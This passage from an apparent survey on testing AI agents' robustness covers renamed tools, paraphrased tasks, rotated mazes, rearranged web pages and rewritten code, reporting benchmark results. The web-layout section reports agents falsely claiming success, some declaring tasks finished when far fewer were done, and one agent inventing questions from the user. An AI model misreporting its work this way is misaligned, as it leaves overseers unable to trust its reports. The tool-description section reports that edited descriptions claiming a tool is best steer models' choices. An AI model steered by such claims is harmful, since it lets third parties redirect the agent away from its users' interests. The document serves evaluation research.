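The most common cause of false alarms was the transformation itself. One misspelling that was meant to be harmless turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile. Replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review might be fine for many purposes, but it can legitimately raise the review's sentiment score. Other false alarms came from comparing outputs. A program might treat two ways of saying "unknown" as different answers, or miss that "son" and "successor" can both describe how Charles II was related to Charles I. Terragni (2026)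 explains in *From Untestable to Testable* that the program that compares answers effectively becomes part of the test, so its mistakes can make the test results wrong.

Rerunning a failed test doesn't rule out a bad transformation. Cho and colleagues ran the failing cases nine more times. Among the failures they had checked by hand, 46% of those caused by a bad transformation recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real faults. A variant that changes the question will keep producing a different answer, so a very repeatable failure is a reason to reread the variant before blaming the agent.

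### Equivalence by final state

For agents that act on a database or a calendar, the tester can compare the final states that two instructions require instead of comparing their texts. Gupta decides whether instructions are equivalent this way, using the final state that his verifiers already check. In one of his tasks, the agent must book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for Bob. A rewording is equivalent if it still requires a confirmed seat for Bob on the flight that costs 300 rather than the one that costs 500.

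Under this standard, the Gemini 2.0 Flash agents passed 96.9% of runs with the original wording and 88.1% with the medium level of rewording. Each figure covers 160 runs on only 20 tasks, so the difference is 14 runs. The drop doesn't measure the effect of paraphrasing alone, because the medium level also included distractors, as well as corrections made partway through a task, which change when the agent gets information.

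Final states make it much easier to compare results, but matching final states don't prove that two instructions mean the same thing. "Confirm the order" and "Confirm the order, but ask the customer first" can produce identical entries in the order database. So can the original order request and its faulty paraphrase, if the database doesn't record reservations. The tester should therefore include relevant side effects in the state, such as messages sent, reservations made and permissions requested. The tester should still compare the constraints in the two texts, and needs a separate check for agents that pass because they ignore the instruction.

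### When new values change the task

Replacing the values in a problem can look like rewording because the sentences barely change. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions. Twenty-one of the models scored higher on the original questions than the centre of their scores on the new sets. The researchers suggested that some originals might have appeared in the models' training data, and that the models were imitating familiar reasoning steps instead of reasoning logically.

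Mirzadeh and colleagues tested name changes and number changes separately. Scores stayed much closer to the originals when only names changed than when numbers changed. Unlike new names, new numbers require a different calculation with a different answer. The researchers said they chose number ranges close to the originals so that the test would measure reasoning rather than arithmetic.

In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) found that the new questions nevertheless contained larger whole numbers overall. They measured each question's load by adding the base-10 logarithms of its numbers. A question about 12 mugs at 5 dollars each has a load of 1.78, while one about 120 mugs at 50 dollars each has a load of 3.78, although both require the same reasoning.

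A retest of 20 of the models allowed for the basic difficulty that all versions of a question share. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change, and in four of those the change was no longer significant after adjusting for the size of the numbers. When the models wrote code to do the calculation, larger numbers no longer had a significant effect.

The other 12 models may also have been affected, because 100 original questions may be too few to detect a small drop. Arithmetic also doesn't explain the results for two models, gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B. They did worse on the new questions only with the original prompt, and the researchers found no better explanation than patterns learned in training. All the retested models had fewer than 30 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about the strongest current models.

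Some numbers are only labels. Changing order 4417 to order 9023 is cosmetic if the tester updates the database to match, because the agent only has to copy the number. Changing "one unit" to "twelve units" is not cosmetic, because the agent may then need twelve calls to `reserve` but has only six steps.

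## Renaming tools and actions

A tool name is a label, like an order number, but the agent has to write it as well as read it. So a tester who renames a tool must replace the old name in the text the agent reads and translate the new name back in the agent's calls. The hard part is finding every place where the old name appears.

### Everywhere a name appears

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, note that the common standards for connecting models to tools show the model each tool's name, description and parameters (the named inputs it accepts). The rest of the interface is the format for writing a call and any other text that mentions a tool.

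Suppose the tester renames `lookup` to `find` and its parameter `order_number` to `order_no`.

| Part of the interface | Original | Renamed |
|---|---|---|
| Name | `lookup` | `find` |
| Description | Returns the item code for an order | Unchanged |
| Parameter | `order_number` | `order_no` |
| Example call in the prompt | `lookup(order_number=1001)` | `find(order_no=1001)` |
| Hint in another tool's output | "No item code. Run lookup first." | "No item code. Run find first." |
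| Error message | "lookup needs order_number" | "find needs order_no" |

Gu and colleagues rename actions with a thin translating program like the one described earlier. It translates the opening prompt and everything the environment returns, and it rejects any call that uses an old name. If it accepted both `lookup` and `find`, an agent that used the old name out of habit would still succeed, and the test would not detect the habit.

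Simple search-and-replace can corrupt names, both when renaming them and when translating them back. BabyAI, a grid world in which an agent follows instructions, has an action called `toggle` and another called `toggle and go through`. A script that replaces `toggle` with `switch` before handling the longer name produces `switch and go through`, which isn't a valid action under either set of names. Translating `z1` back before `z13` causes the same problem. The script should match whole names, longest first. It should also leave data unchanged, because the word "lookup" in a customer's note doesn't refer to the tool.

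### Sixteen environments under new names

Gu and colleagues applied their method, PIPE (Perturb Interface Protocol for Evaluation), to 16 environments, six from the AgentBench collection and ten from AgentGym. The tasks include shopping on a simulated website, querying databases, doing household chores in a text game and running simulated science experiments.

Each environment had two renamed versions, both meant to keep the description of what each action does. One used synonyms. For example, in WebShop, AgentGym's shopping environment, `search` became `find` and `click` became `press`. The other used meaningless symbols such as `z1` and `z2`. Several reviewers checked that each synonym expressed the same intent as the original and made the action neither easier nor harder to understand.

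The study mainly examined what happens when developers train an agent on recorded trajectories, so that it learns to reproduce the steps a stronger model took to complete many tasks. Other researchers had already trained AgentLM, in three sizes, and Agent-FLAN on AgentBench recordings. The table compares these models' scores on AgentBench's version of WebShop with those of three OpenAI models.

| Agent | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
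|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-7b | 55.2 | 1.25 | 2.4 |
| AgentLM-14b | 61.2 | 4.44 | 3.08 |
| AgentLM-70b | 50.2 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Agent-FLAN | 46.1 | 13.6 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3 | 44.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.25 |

Changing two words, the names of this environment's only actions, lowered AgentLM-14b's score by more than 90%. But the table doesn't show how AgentLM's base model, LLaMA 2, performs with the new names. LLaMA 2 might also do badly with them.

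Gu and colleagues filled this gap by testing four models before and after training them on AgentGym recordings. The next table shows the percentage of ALFWorld household tasks that each model completed with the original names, with synonyms and with symbols, in that order.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4b | 7.5, 7, 5 | 30.5, 10.5, 4.5 |
| Gemma3-12b | 22.5, 25, 27 | 46, 31.5, 13 |
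| Qwen3-8b | 46, 47, 52 | 51, 36.5, 37.5 |
| Qwen3-14b | 50.5, 49, 45 | 55, 44, 36 |

Before training, the new names made almost no difference on average. After training, they lowered the four models' scores by an average of 19 points. Both Qwen models also did worse under the new names than they had before training.

In SciWorld, the science environment, renaming lowered scores by an average of 6 points for the untrained models and 26 points for the trained ones. Every trained model still scored higher than its untrained version under the new names. Evidently, only part of what these models learned in training depended on the original names.

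Trained models also did much better in AgentGym's version of WebShop than AgentLM did in AgentBench's. Qwen3-8b, for example, scored 86.4 with the original names, 80.4 with synonyms and 84.7 with symbols. AgentGym provides 3,930 recordings for this environment, compared with 351 in AgentLM's training set, but the base models also differ, so the number of recordings may not explain the better results.

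Gu and colleagues suggest that agents memorise names when they have to learn many actions from limited data. SciWorld, with 26 actions, and ALFWorld, with 13, fit this explanation, but other environments fit it less well. AgentBench's WebShop has only two actions and had the largest drop. AgentGym's weather environment has 19 actions and only 311 recordings, yet renaming lowered the trained models' scores there by an average of less than 6 points. The weather result is weak evidence against the explanation because it rests on only 20 tasks.

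### Calling tools that no longer exist

Some trained agents kept writing `click` after the action was renamed `press`. In one WebShop run, the agent did so even after an error message named the correct action. In ALFWorld, an agent tried to `go to` a desk, received an instruction to use `navigate to`, and then tried to `go to` a drawer.

Calls to old names were common after training. In SciWorld, the trained Gemma3-4b made an average of 13.2 such calls per task when the new names were synonyms and 14.3 when they were symbols, up from 0.15 and 0.01 before training. Qwen3-8b went from almost none to 3.7 with synonyms and 6.7 with symbols. These counts are better evidence of memorised names than the scores are. Difficulty alone could lower a score, but it wouldn't explain why training made an agent so much more likely to use names that aren't in the new instructions.

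A synonym can also disrupt an agent more than a meaningless symbol does, so testers can't assume that stranger names will do more damage. In AgentGym's WebShop, the trained Gemma3-4b used the old names in 4.0 calls per task with synonyms and 0.09 with symbols. Its score fell from 85.8 to 50.6 with synonyms but only to 75.0 with symbols. Perhaps `find` and `press` left the interface familiar enough to trigger the old routine.

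Agents without this training sometimes use old names too. In one database environment, a symbol replaced the "sql" label that opens a block of code. Qwen3-8b without this training used the old label 0.81 times per task, and its score fell from 14.5 to 2.5. The label is standard in programming text, so the model had almost certainly been exposed to it many times, and a control agent with no such exposure is hard to find.

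Counting old names misses some failures. One agent had to find a medal total in a database, but it skipped the query and answered with the column heading "Total". It then invented two more questions from the user and answered those too.

### Were the renamed tasks harder?

Gu and colleagues conclude that renaming did not make the tasks harder in general, because most agents without the special training showed small or mixed changes. GPT-3.5 improved in AgentBench's WebShop. Small changes mean little, since the study reports one score per condition without error bars. On 20 questions about films, the untrained Gemma3-4b scored 40% with the original names and 75% with the symbols, a difference of only seven questions.

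GPT-5-mini's score fell from 36.2 to 1.25 across 200 tasks, which is too large a drop to dismiss. The symbols can't have made the task impossible, since GPT-3.5 scored 50.5 with the same ones. Memorised names are also unlikely to be the cause, because when GPT-5-mini fell from 21.9 to 6.7 with synonyms and 7.3 with symbols in AgentGym's WebShop, it made no calls to the old names in either version. It may have written calls that the translating program couldn't read or stopped early, but only the transcripts would show which.

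This weakens the case that memorisation explains all of AgentLM-14b's fall to 3.08 under symbols. Its fall to 4.44 under synonyms is more convincing evidence of memorisation, because all three OpenAI models scored at least 34 under those names.

TextCraft, a crafting game, shows a problem with the symbol versions. In the original prompt, the agent can "get" an object, and "get" is both the action's name and its only explanation. The renaming program replaced the word everywhere, so the new prompt reads "can z1 an object (ingredients) from the z2 or the environment", and the agent has to guess what `z1` does. The untrained Gemma3-4b scored 42 with the original names, 43 with synonyms and 24 with symbols, while GPT-5-mini scored 95 with the original names and 94 with symbols. A capable model can work out the meaning, but the symbol prompt still lacks information that the original contains.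 The prompt should have read "use z1 to get an object".

The AgentBench version of ALFWorld has a different limitation. It renames only the labels that mark the agent's thoughts and actions, not the household actions themselves. AgentLM-14b's score there fell from 40 to 30 with synonyms and to 0 with symbols, which therefore shows that the model depends on the output format. "MOVE" was also a poor synonym for "ACTION", because it could suggest that the agent should only walk somewhere.

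The before-and-after results in AgentGym are the most reliable part of the study. They are good evidence that training on recordings made these four models more dependent on familiar names in ALFWorld and SciWorld.

### Measuring the preference for old names

A score shows whether an agent can manage without the old names. Gu and colleagues also measured which names an agent prefers when both work. They listed every action under its original name and its synonym, told the agent that the two were equivalent, and counted how often it used each. Their measure, Interface Reliance (IR), is

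IR = exp[ (1/K) × Σ log( (oₖ + α) / (sₖ + α) ) ].

K is the number of tasks, oₖ is the number of calls to original names in task k, and sₖ is the number of calls to synonyms. The smoothing constant α, usually 1, prevents division by zero. The formula gives the geometric mean of the ratios, so 1 means no overall preference and higher values mean a preference for the original names.

Suppose an agent uses original names nine times and synonyms once in one task, then uses each kind four times in another. With α = 1 added to each count, the ratios of original names to synonyms are (9 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 5 and (4 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 1. Their geometric mean is √5, or about 2.24, while their ordinary average is 3.

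The geometric mean stops long tasks from dominating the average ratio. For example, GPT-3.5 often made one call to a synonym and none to an original name in a BabyAI task, for a ratio of 0.5. In other tasks it made 20 calls to original names and none to synonyms, for a ratio of 21. The ordinary average of 0.5 and 21 is 10.75, while the geometric mean is 3.24.

Task length still affects the ratio. An agent that uses only original names gets a ratio of 2 in a task that needs one call and 21 in a task that needs 20. IR is therefore better for comparing agents in the same environment than for comparing environments.

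The order of the original and renamed tools has to alternate because many models favour whichever tool comes first. If the original names always came first, this preference would look like a preference for familiar names. Faghih and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 pairs of identical tools, and it used the first correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) likewise found that the first of two identical listings had a share about 72 percentage points higher, although Claude favoured the second.

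Gu and colleagues therefore ran every task twice, once with each order. Their paper describes two ways to combine the runs, which can give different results. Suppose an agent calls the original tool nine times and the synonym zero times in one order, then calls each four times in the other. Averaging the counts gives (6.5 + 1) / (2 + 1) = 2.5, while averaging the logarithms of the two runs' ratios gives the square root of 10 × 1, or about 3.16. A tester should choose one method and report it.

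In SciWorld, the trained models had IR values between 2.65 and 7.69. Gemma3-12b's value rose from 0.22 before training, when it strongly preferred the synonyms, to 4.20 after. Training therefore shifted its preference about nineteenfold, which can't be seen from the final value alone. The low starting value also suggests that the synonyms were not neutral replacements for this model.

An IR near 1 can be misleading. AgentLM-70b had an IR of 0.93 in AgentBench's WebShop, even though its score fell from 50.2 to 2.33 when only the synonyms worked. An agent that makes no valid calls also gets a ratio of 1, because (0 + 1) / (0 + 1) = 1. A tester should report the number of calls alongside IR and should not treat a lack of preference as proof that the agent can work without the old names.

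**Changes during training.** Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8b on recordings for eight passes through the data and tested it after each pass. In AgentBench's database environment, early training raised the score under the original names, lowered it under the new ones and increased IR. With more training, the scores under the new names recovered and IR fell slightly. The recovery was weaker in an environment that uses operating-system commands. In SciWorld, the gap lasted through all eight passes for both Qwen3-8b and Gemma3-4b. A developer who looks only at scores under the original names could therefore select the version of the model that depends most on them.

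### Renamed parameters and reformatted outputs

Agents seem to adapt more easily to changes in some other parts of an interface. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to use 12 tools to answer questions about places in Beijing. They trained one version on demonstrations and another with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The table shows the percentage of 880 questions that each version answered correctly. The last two rows give the range across three tools, renamed one at a time.

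| Change | Untrained | Demonstrations | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Key that holds the inputs renamed | 31.8 | 81.6 | 92.4 |
| Tool output reformatted | 29.3 | 82.2 | 90.5 |
| One tool given a synonym | 24.1 to 30.0 | 75.5 to 81.6 | 87.7 to 91.7 |
| One tool given a random name | 21.6 to 23.2 | 60.2 to 68.4 | 79.2 to 91.0 |

Renaming the key and reformatting the output barely affected the trained models, but these were mild changes. The key changed from `args` to `arguments`, both common names in software. In the paper's example of reformatted output, "location: 116.35,40.22" became "location is 116.35,40.22".

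Random names reduced accuracy more. The model trained on demonstrations lost about twice as many percentage points as the untrained one, or more. Relative to their original accuracy, the losses were similar, at 17% to 27% for the trained model and 21% to 26% for the untrained one, so the larger drop in percentage points doesn't clearly show that demonstrations made the model more fragile. Losses after reinforcement learning were small, which shows that the random names were usable.

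A tiny edit caused one of the larger losses. The model trained on demonstrations scored 66.9% when `get_adult_cost_by_name` became `get_1_adult_cost_by_name`, but 78.5% when the name was completely rewritten as `fetch_grownup_price_using_name`. Confusion about meaning is probably not the main cause. The added "1" could suggest that the tool prices exactly one ticket, but the other two models kept more than 99% of their accuracy.

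Stronger models seem to cope well with moderate changes to names and formats. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, after changing naming conventions, data formats and response formats. Most kept nearly all of their original accuracy, though the models still differed in how well they handled reworded requests. The score was accuracy after the changes divided by accuracy before them, capped at 1, so it hides any improvements. It also combines all the changes, so it can't show which ones mattered.

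*Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less reassuring result. The study tested 11 models on up to 32 versions of a tool interface, and success ranged from complete failure to 97% depending only on the version. But some versions merged tools, split them, or spread one action over several dependent calls. These changes alter the available actions and the number of calls a solution needs, so the range doesn't measure sensitivity to names alone.

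### How much a description can change

PIPE was right to aim for fixed descriptions, because changing one can greatly alter an agent's choices. The tenfold effect mentioned earlier comes from experiments by Faghih and colleagues, who gave models two tools with the same function and edited only one description. When they added that the tool was the most effective and that the model should call it whenever possible, GPT-4.1 used it correctly in 78.3% of cases and the unedited tool in 10.5%. Combining several edits, including claims about popularity and an example of use, raised the ratio to about 12 to 1.

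Either tool could do the job, so GPT-4.1 still solved about 80% of the cases, and its success rate alone would not have revealed the effect. Rewriting a description in a professional or casual tone had far less influence, with ratios of about 1.1 to 1. A tester can therefore vary tone fairly safely but should not add claims about quality, popularity or priority.

In the order task, no other tool competes with `reserve`, so a better description can't draw calls away from another tool. The description can still affect whether an agent uses a tool at all. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026), the model Phi-4 used its tool in 45%, 92% or 77% of graph problems, depending on which of three descriptions it received. Moving the description to the system prompt also changed how often models called the tool, so the tester should keep the description's position fixed.

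The size of an edit does not reliably predict its effect. *AgentPerturb* (2026) compared 67 changes to the tools of one model, Hunyuan-3-High. Replacing a description was the smallest kind of edit but caused the largest drop in success, while removing a tool or adding a fake one lowered success by only about five percentage points. A new description can leave out something the agent needs, so a tester should check for missing information before concluding that the model is too sensitive to wording.

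### How new names change the task

A new name can make a tool sound riskier than it is, as in the earlier example of `force_confirm`. It can also make a tool sound safer or restricted. `preview_reserve` suggests that nothing will happen, and `admin_lookup` suggests that the agent may need special permission. One renaming in *ToolRobustBench* (2026) gives a tool an internal-looking name, which a cautious agent could reasonably take as a sign that it shouldn't call the tool. Renaming a parameter can also mislead the agent. For example, changing `order_number` to `order_id` can cause confusion because many shops have both, and they are often different numbers.

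**Name collisions.** If two tools receive the same new name, the program can't determine which one the agent is calling. Near-collisions are harder to spot. Renaming `lookup` to `check_order` and `confirm` to `verify_order` would make the two tools sound interchangeable, though one of them completes the sale. *ToolRobustBench* has a separate test that makes neighbouring tools more alike, and this kind of change fits better there. A new name can also collide with one the agent saw in training. PIPE changed `get` to `take` in TextCraft, but `take` was already an action in the ALFWorld recordings.

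Before the test begins, a script can search every message for old names, to catch hints that still recommend a renamed tool such as `lookup`. It should also check that the renaming hasn't changed text that should stay the same. If `confirm` becomes `complete` and the renaming also changes the order's status from "confirmed" to "completed", the success checker may fail a correct run.

PIPE's error messages name the replacement action, which gives the agent extra help. That help makes it more striking when the agent keeps using the old name, but a tester who wants the two versions to match exactly should return equally informative errors in both.

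**Parser failures.** A parser is the program that reads the agent's call and decides which action to run. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) gives the example of a call that names `employees` when the database contains only `employee_counts`. A strict parser rejects the call, while a more tolerant one finds the closest match. If the original order system accepts `order number` with a space but the renamed version requires `order_no` exactly, the variant has a stricter parser as well as a new name.

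The final score does not distinguish a parser failure from the agent's use of a memorised name. The tester should therefore record whether each rejected call had an old name, an unknown name, a wrong parameter or an unreadable format. Such a log might have explained GPT-5-mini's score of 1.25.

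## Rearranging maps, screens and code

Instead of renaming things, a tester can keep their labels and rearrange them, by turning a maze on its side, moving a button on a page or splitting a function in two. It is harder to tell whether such a change is cosmetic, because position often determines what an agent can see and reach. Square grids are the easy case, since their symmetries give exact translations.

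### Turning a maze

When a maze turns, its compass directions turn with it. The table shows how to translate each move. Transposition swaps rows with columns.

| Original move | Quarter turn clockwise | Left-right reflection | Transposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Right | Up | Left |
| Right | Down | Left | Down |
| Down | Left | Down | Right |
| Left | Up | Right | Up |

An agent that went up and then right on the original map should go right and then down after the map is rotated a quarter turn clockwise. The walls rotate too, so a move that hit a wall before still hits one, and the transition equation holds for every cell.

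Arghal and colleagues applied these three transformations when they tested the language model GPT-OSS-20B, and also swapped the start with the goal. The grids were 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 cells wide, with six wall densities from open floor to a maze without loops. They generated 10 random grids for each combination of size and density, 300 in all, and ran the model 10 times on each. A run ended in failure if the model used more than 1.5 times as many moves as the shortest path.

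They compared each grid with its transformed version using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the differences within pairs tend in one direction. The p-values ranged from 0.311 to 0.949 for the success rate and from 0.179 to 0.838 for the share of moves that were optimal, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. Accuracy fell steadily as the grids became larger and denser, so the same measures did respond to real difficulty.

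The model receives the maze as rows of symbols, so rotating the maze changes the text. In a grid 15 cells wide, the cell to the right is the next symbol, while the cell below comes about 15 symbols later. A quarter turn swaps these two relationships, so a horizontal corridor changes from an unbroken run of identical symbols to one symbol on each of several lines. The rotation would not affect an ideal solver, but one of these layouts might be easier for a language model to follow.

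The test could easily miss such a preference. If the model follows horizontal corridors better than vertical ones, a quarter turn would help it in some mazes and hurt it in others. When the program that draws the random grids has no preferred direction, these gains and losses balance out, and the test shows no overall effect however strong the preference is. A non-significant result doesn't prove invariance in any case, and this design may have made one likely. The tester could instead compare moves along rows with moves along columns, or start from mazes that all run in the same direction.

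Swapping the start and the goal is also less exact than the other three changes. The shortest path stays the same length because every move can be reversed, but the number of possible first moves can change. If the start is at the end of a corridor and the goal is in an open room, the agent has only one first move in the original and may have four after the swap, so no one-to-one translation can match the two starting cells. Arghal and colleagues call all four changes "iso-difficulty" transformations, which is a looser claim than isomorphism and fits the swap better.

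Their result applies only to mazes the agent can see in full. They tried hiding parts of the map, but the model retraced its steps and walked into walls even without any transformation, so they dropped that version.

### A key that opens nothing

Adding an object affected the model more than turning the map did. Arghal and colleagues placed a locked door on the way to the goal and a key elsewhere in the grid. The model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. After they removed the door and left the key, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them.

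On average, 97.2% of the model's moves were optimal. Of the few that were not, 75% went towards the key.

The key drew the model more strongly when taking it did not lengthen the path. In the grid described earlier, where two equally short paths led to the goal, the model took the key in 67.3% of runs. Its success rate was 71.4% with the key and 75.5% in matching grids without it. The study does not report how often the model took the same path when the key was absent, so an existing preference for that side could explain part of the 67.3%.

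The key is a structurally harmless addition. It creates extra states, because the agent may or may not be carrying it, but a many-to-one mapping can merge these with the original states. It adds no new action, because the agent picks it up by walking over it. The instructions explained that keys unlock doors, which may have made the key seem relevant, although the map showed that there was no door.

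Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with goals because collecting keys is common in games. A tester could check this by replacing the key with a stone. If the model goes to the stone just as often, the word "key" isn't the reason.

### When moving a button changes the task

When the buttons on a screen move, the correct click positions move with them, just as the correct moves in a maze turn with the map. Suppose the order page swaps the positions of `reserve` and `confirm`. An agent that looks for the label still clicks the right button, but one that clicks where `reserve` used to be presses `confirm`, and the environment rejects the call because there is no reservation yet. The swap is cosmetic as long as both buttons stay visible and work as before.

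If a roomier layout pushes `confirm` below the bottom of the window, an agent that works from screenshots has to scroll before it can click, and scrolling uses one of its six steps. The shortest solution grows from three steps to four, as it did in the layout that split the tools over two pages.

Many web agents don't need to scroll because they read the DOM, the browser's structured list of everything on the page, and choose an element from it. For these agents, `confirm` is still one step away. The same edit can therefore be structural for one agent and cosmetic for another, so a tester comparing the two has to check the variant for each.

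| Change to the order page | Agent that sees screenshots | Agent that reads the DOM |
|---|---|---|
| Two visible buttons swap places | Cosmetic | Cosmetic, if the order of the list carries no information |
| `confirm` moves below the window | Structural, because it adds a scroll | Usually cosmetic |
| `confirm` moves into a closed menu | Structural, because it adds a click and hides an option | Structural if the menu must be open before the button works |
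| A banner covers `confirm` | Structural, because the button disappears | Structural if the click lands on the banner |

Moving an item can also change the order in which the agent reads the options. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), AI shopping agents chose the product they saw first in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% of those where other cues were weak. The tester should alternate the order, as with the identical tools.

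The order of a list is sometimes information. A search page may put the best match first, and a checkout page may list the default address at the top. Shuffling those lists removes evidence that a sensible agent would use, so a tester should shuffle only lists whose order means nothing.

It is also hard to move one item by itself. *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?* (2026) describes 48 variants of pages from sites such as Amazon and Booking. Each variant changes one property of one item, such as its position, order or size. Changing an item's colour affects only that item, but moving the top item down puts another in its place. A fall in clicks on the moved item may therefore partly reflect the advantage its replacement gained.

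### Changing what a click does

Some tests keep the page the same but change what an action does. In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) built ten websites with 149 tasks and ran eight models on them under seven conditions. In two of these conditions, certain buttons needed a double click instead of a single click, and only one of the two displayed the new rule on the page.

The scores below are the average share of checkpoints the models passed. The last column gives the average number of steps taken by computer science students, who completed everything in every condition.

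| Condition | What changes | Models' score | Steps taken by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | 54% | 7.0 |
| Noise | Decoys, hidden elements and broken-up text in the page's code | 50% | 7.0 |
| Chaos | Size, angle and position of what appears on the page | 46% | 7.0 |
| Failure | Some clicks and typed text have no effect | 46% | 10.3 |
| Pop-up | Windows interrupt the task | 43% | 9.7 |
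| Double click, announced | Some buttons need two clicks | 31% | 7.8 |
| Double click, unannounced | The same, without notice | 26% | 7.7 |

The double-click versions are designed to change the structure. A click that used to open a page now only selects the button, so the transition equation fails. The low scores show that the models adapted badly to a new rule, but they don't measure sensitivity to appearance. Chaos comes closest to a layout test, and it lowered the models' scores by about 8 points.

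Lack of information explains little of the double-click result. In the announced version, a notice on the page explains how to perform the old action in the new way, which makes the change resemble a renaming. The models still lost about 23 points, only 5 fewer than without the notice. The benefit varied by model, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro each scored about 10 points higher with the notice.

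The step limit probably made the losses larger. Each run could last at most 100 steps, and without the notice the models averaged between 82 and 98 steps, so many runs must have reached or nearly reached the limit. People needed less than one extra step. All eight models are older than the current generation, which may adapt better.

### Layout tests of web agents

In *WebPageBench*, Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues (2026) built six imitation websites on which a single setting changes one control at a time, for example by replacing a pop-up calendar with a field for typing the date. The request and the success conditions stay the same. The success checker reads a log of events, such as an item being added to the basket. Every version of a control produces the same event, so a new layout can't make the checker reject a correct run.

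Keeping the request and the checker fixed does not make the change cosmetic. An agent can pick a date from the calendar with one click, but to fill in the typed field it has to convert "4 October 2026" into numerals. Emelyanov and colleagues acknowledge that a new control also brings different page code, a different number of actions and different coordinates. Of their 87 variants, 82 change exactly one control, so the set should be good for identifying which controls cause trouble. The published scores combine the variants with the originals, so they don't show this yet.

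The event log also showed false claims of success. One agent declared every task finished but had met the conditions for only 59% of them. Bai and colleagues found the same problem, and it grew worse when a click's effect changed. In the worst case, claimed successes outnumbered real ones by 5.3 to 1. A tester who relies on an agent's own report could miss most of the failures that a new layout causes.

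In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) rebuilt three whole websites, an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, in six versions each, most of them modelled on different eras of web design. They used the same 231 goals and the same data in every version, and they attribute any difference in performance solely to the version.

That is fair, but versions differ in more than appearance. Some old pages put the search box at the bottom and give long articles no table of contents. A modern page may show pop-up advertisements, or suggest search terms as the agent types. These differences add steps, remove shortcuts and supply information, so they are layout leaks in a test of cosmetic invariance. They do belong in a test of Ishmam and Marino's own question, which is whether current agents will cope with the web as it changes.

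Ishmam and Marino found that agents working from images were vulnerable to the changes, while agents working from text became brittle after training on a single version. Training on several versions helped, raising the score of one small model, Qwen-3 4B, from 20.4% to 37.7%. They also note that the oldest pages are often harder to navigate by eye but have simpler code, which can make them easier for an agent that reads text. The same redesign can therefore make a page harder for one agent and easier for another.

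*RealGUINoise* (2026) reports a seemingly opposite result. Under visual noise, three agents that click on screen coordinates lost only 6.6%, 10.1% and 12.5% of their performance, compared with 41.4% for Browser-Use, an agent that also reads the page's structure. The two findings can both be true, because relying on a list of elements hurts performance when the list no longer matches the screen, for instance when something covers a listed button, while relying on the picture hurts more when the whole page has been redesigned.

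Changing a page's look may hardly affect agents if its underlying structure stays intact. *Affora* (2026) describes five page components in sixteen themes and six layouts, including extreme combinations, and the agents succeeded in every run. Even the agent that worked from images received a numbered list of clickable items, so the result is only weak evidence about agents that must find a button from raw pixels.

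*OpenApps* (2025) provides a useful baseline with six simple apps, including a calendar and a messenger, whose appearance and content a tester can change separately. Agents were fairly consistent when repeating a task in one fixed version of an app, but their reliability could vary drastically between versions. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a review of such benchmarks, notes that OpenApps has no separate automated check that each generated task is sound. A low score in one version could therefore result from changes that broke the task.

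### Rewriting a codebase

Programmers can write the same behaviour in many ways, so testers have many rearrangements to choose from. In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested agents that fix reported problems in existing software. They wrote 14 automatic rewrites that should leave a program's behaviour unchanged. Some reorganise code, for example by swapping the two branches of an "if" statement and reversing its condition. One renames variables, and others insert code that does nothing.

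The hard part was deciding where each rewrite is safe. Swapping a + b for b + a doesn't change the result for numbers, but it joins text in the wrong order. Even adding a method that does nothing can change the behavior of a program that inspects the list of its own methods. The researchers' program skipped any place where it could not establish that a rewrite was safe.

Mahmud and colleagues then applied each rewrite wherever it fit in three projects with 42,971 tests in total. Every test gave the same result as before, though they note that this is not a proof. They checked the rewrites one at a time and did not rerun the tests on the finished variants, each of which combined three rewrites. They did not change the test files, so the standard for a successful fix stayed the same.

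The experiment used 54 issues from two collections, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Four models each ran in two scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its work. There were 16 configurations of model, scaffold and collection. For every issue, each agent ran 20 times on the original code and once on each of 20 variants.

The success rate fell in 13 configurations, six of them by a statistically significant amount. The largest drop was 6.7 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro with mini-SWE agent, the simpler scaffold. Three issues accounted for about two-thirds of that drop.

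No model was consistently robust. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.6-27B lost 0.2 points in the mini-SWE agent scaffold and 5.5 in OpenCode, while MiniMax M2.5 lost 2.7 and 0.5 respectively. To learn how a product will behave, a tester should therefore test the model in the scaffold the product uses.

The increase in cost was more widespread than the drop in success. Among successful runs, the cost rose by 4.0% to 22.9% in all eight configurations on SWE-bench Verified. The number of steps never rose by more than 9.9%, so the agents were mostly spending more on each step.

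Part of this effect comes from changes to the agent's environment rather than from unfamiliar appearance. The rewrites preserve what the program does, but the agent has to search and edit the program's files, and the inserted code gives it more to read. Two of the rewrites also add decoys, such as an empty method with a name taken from the issue description. An agent that searches for that name gets extra results, which sidetracked Claude Opus 4.5 in one run.

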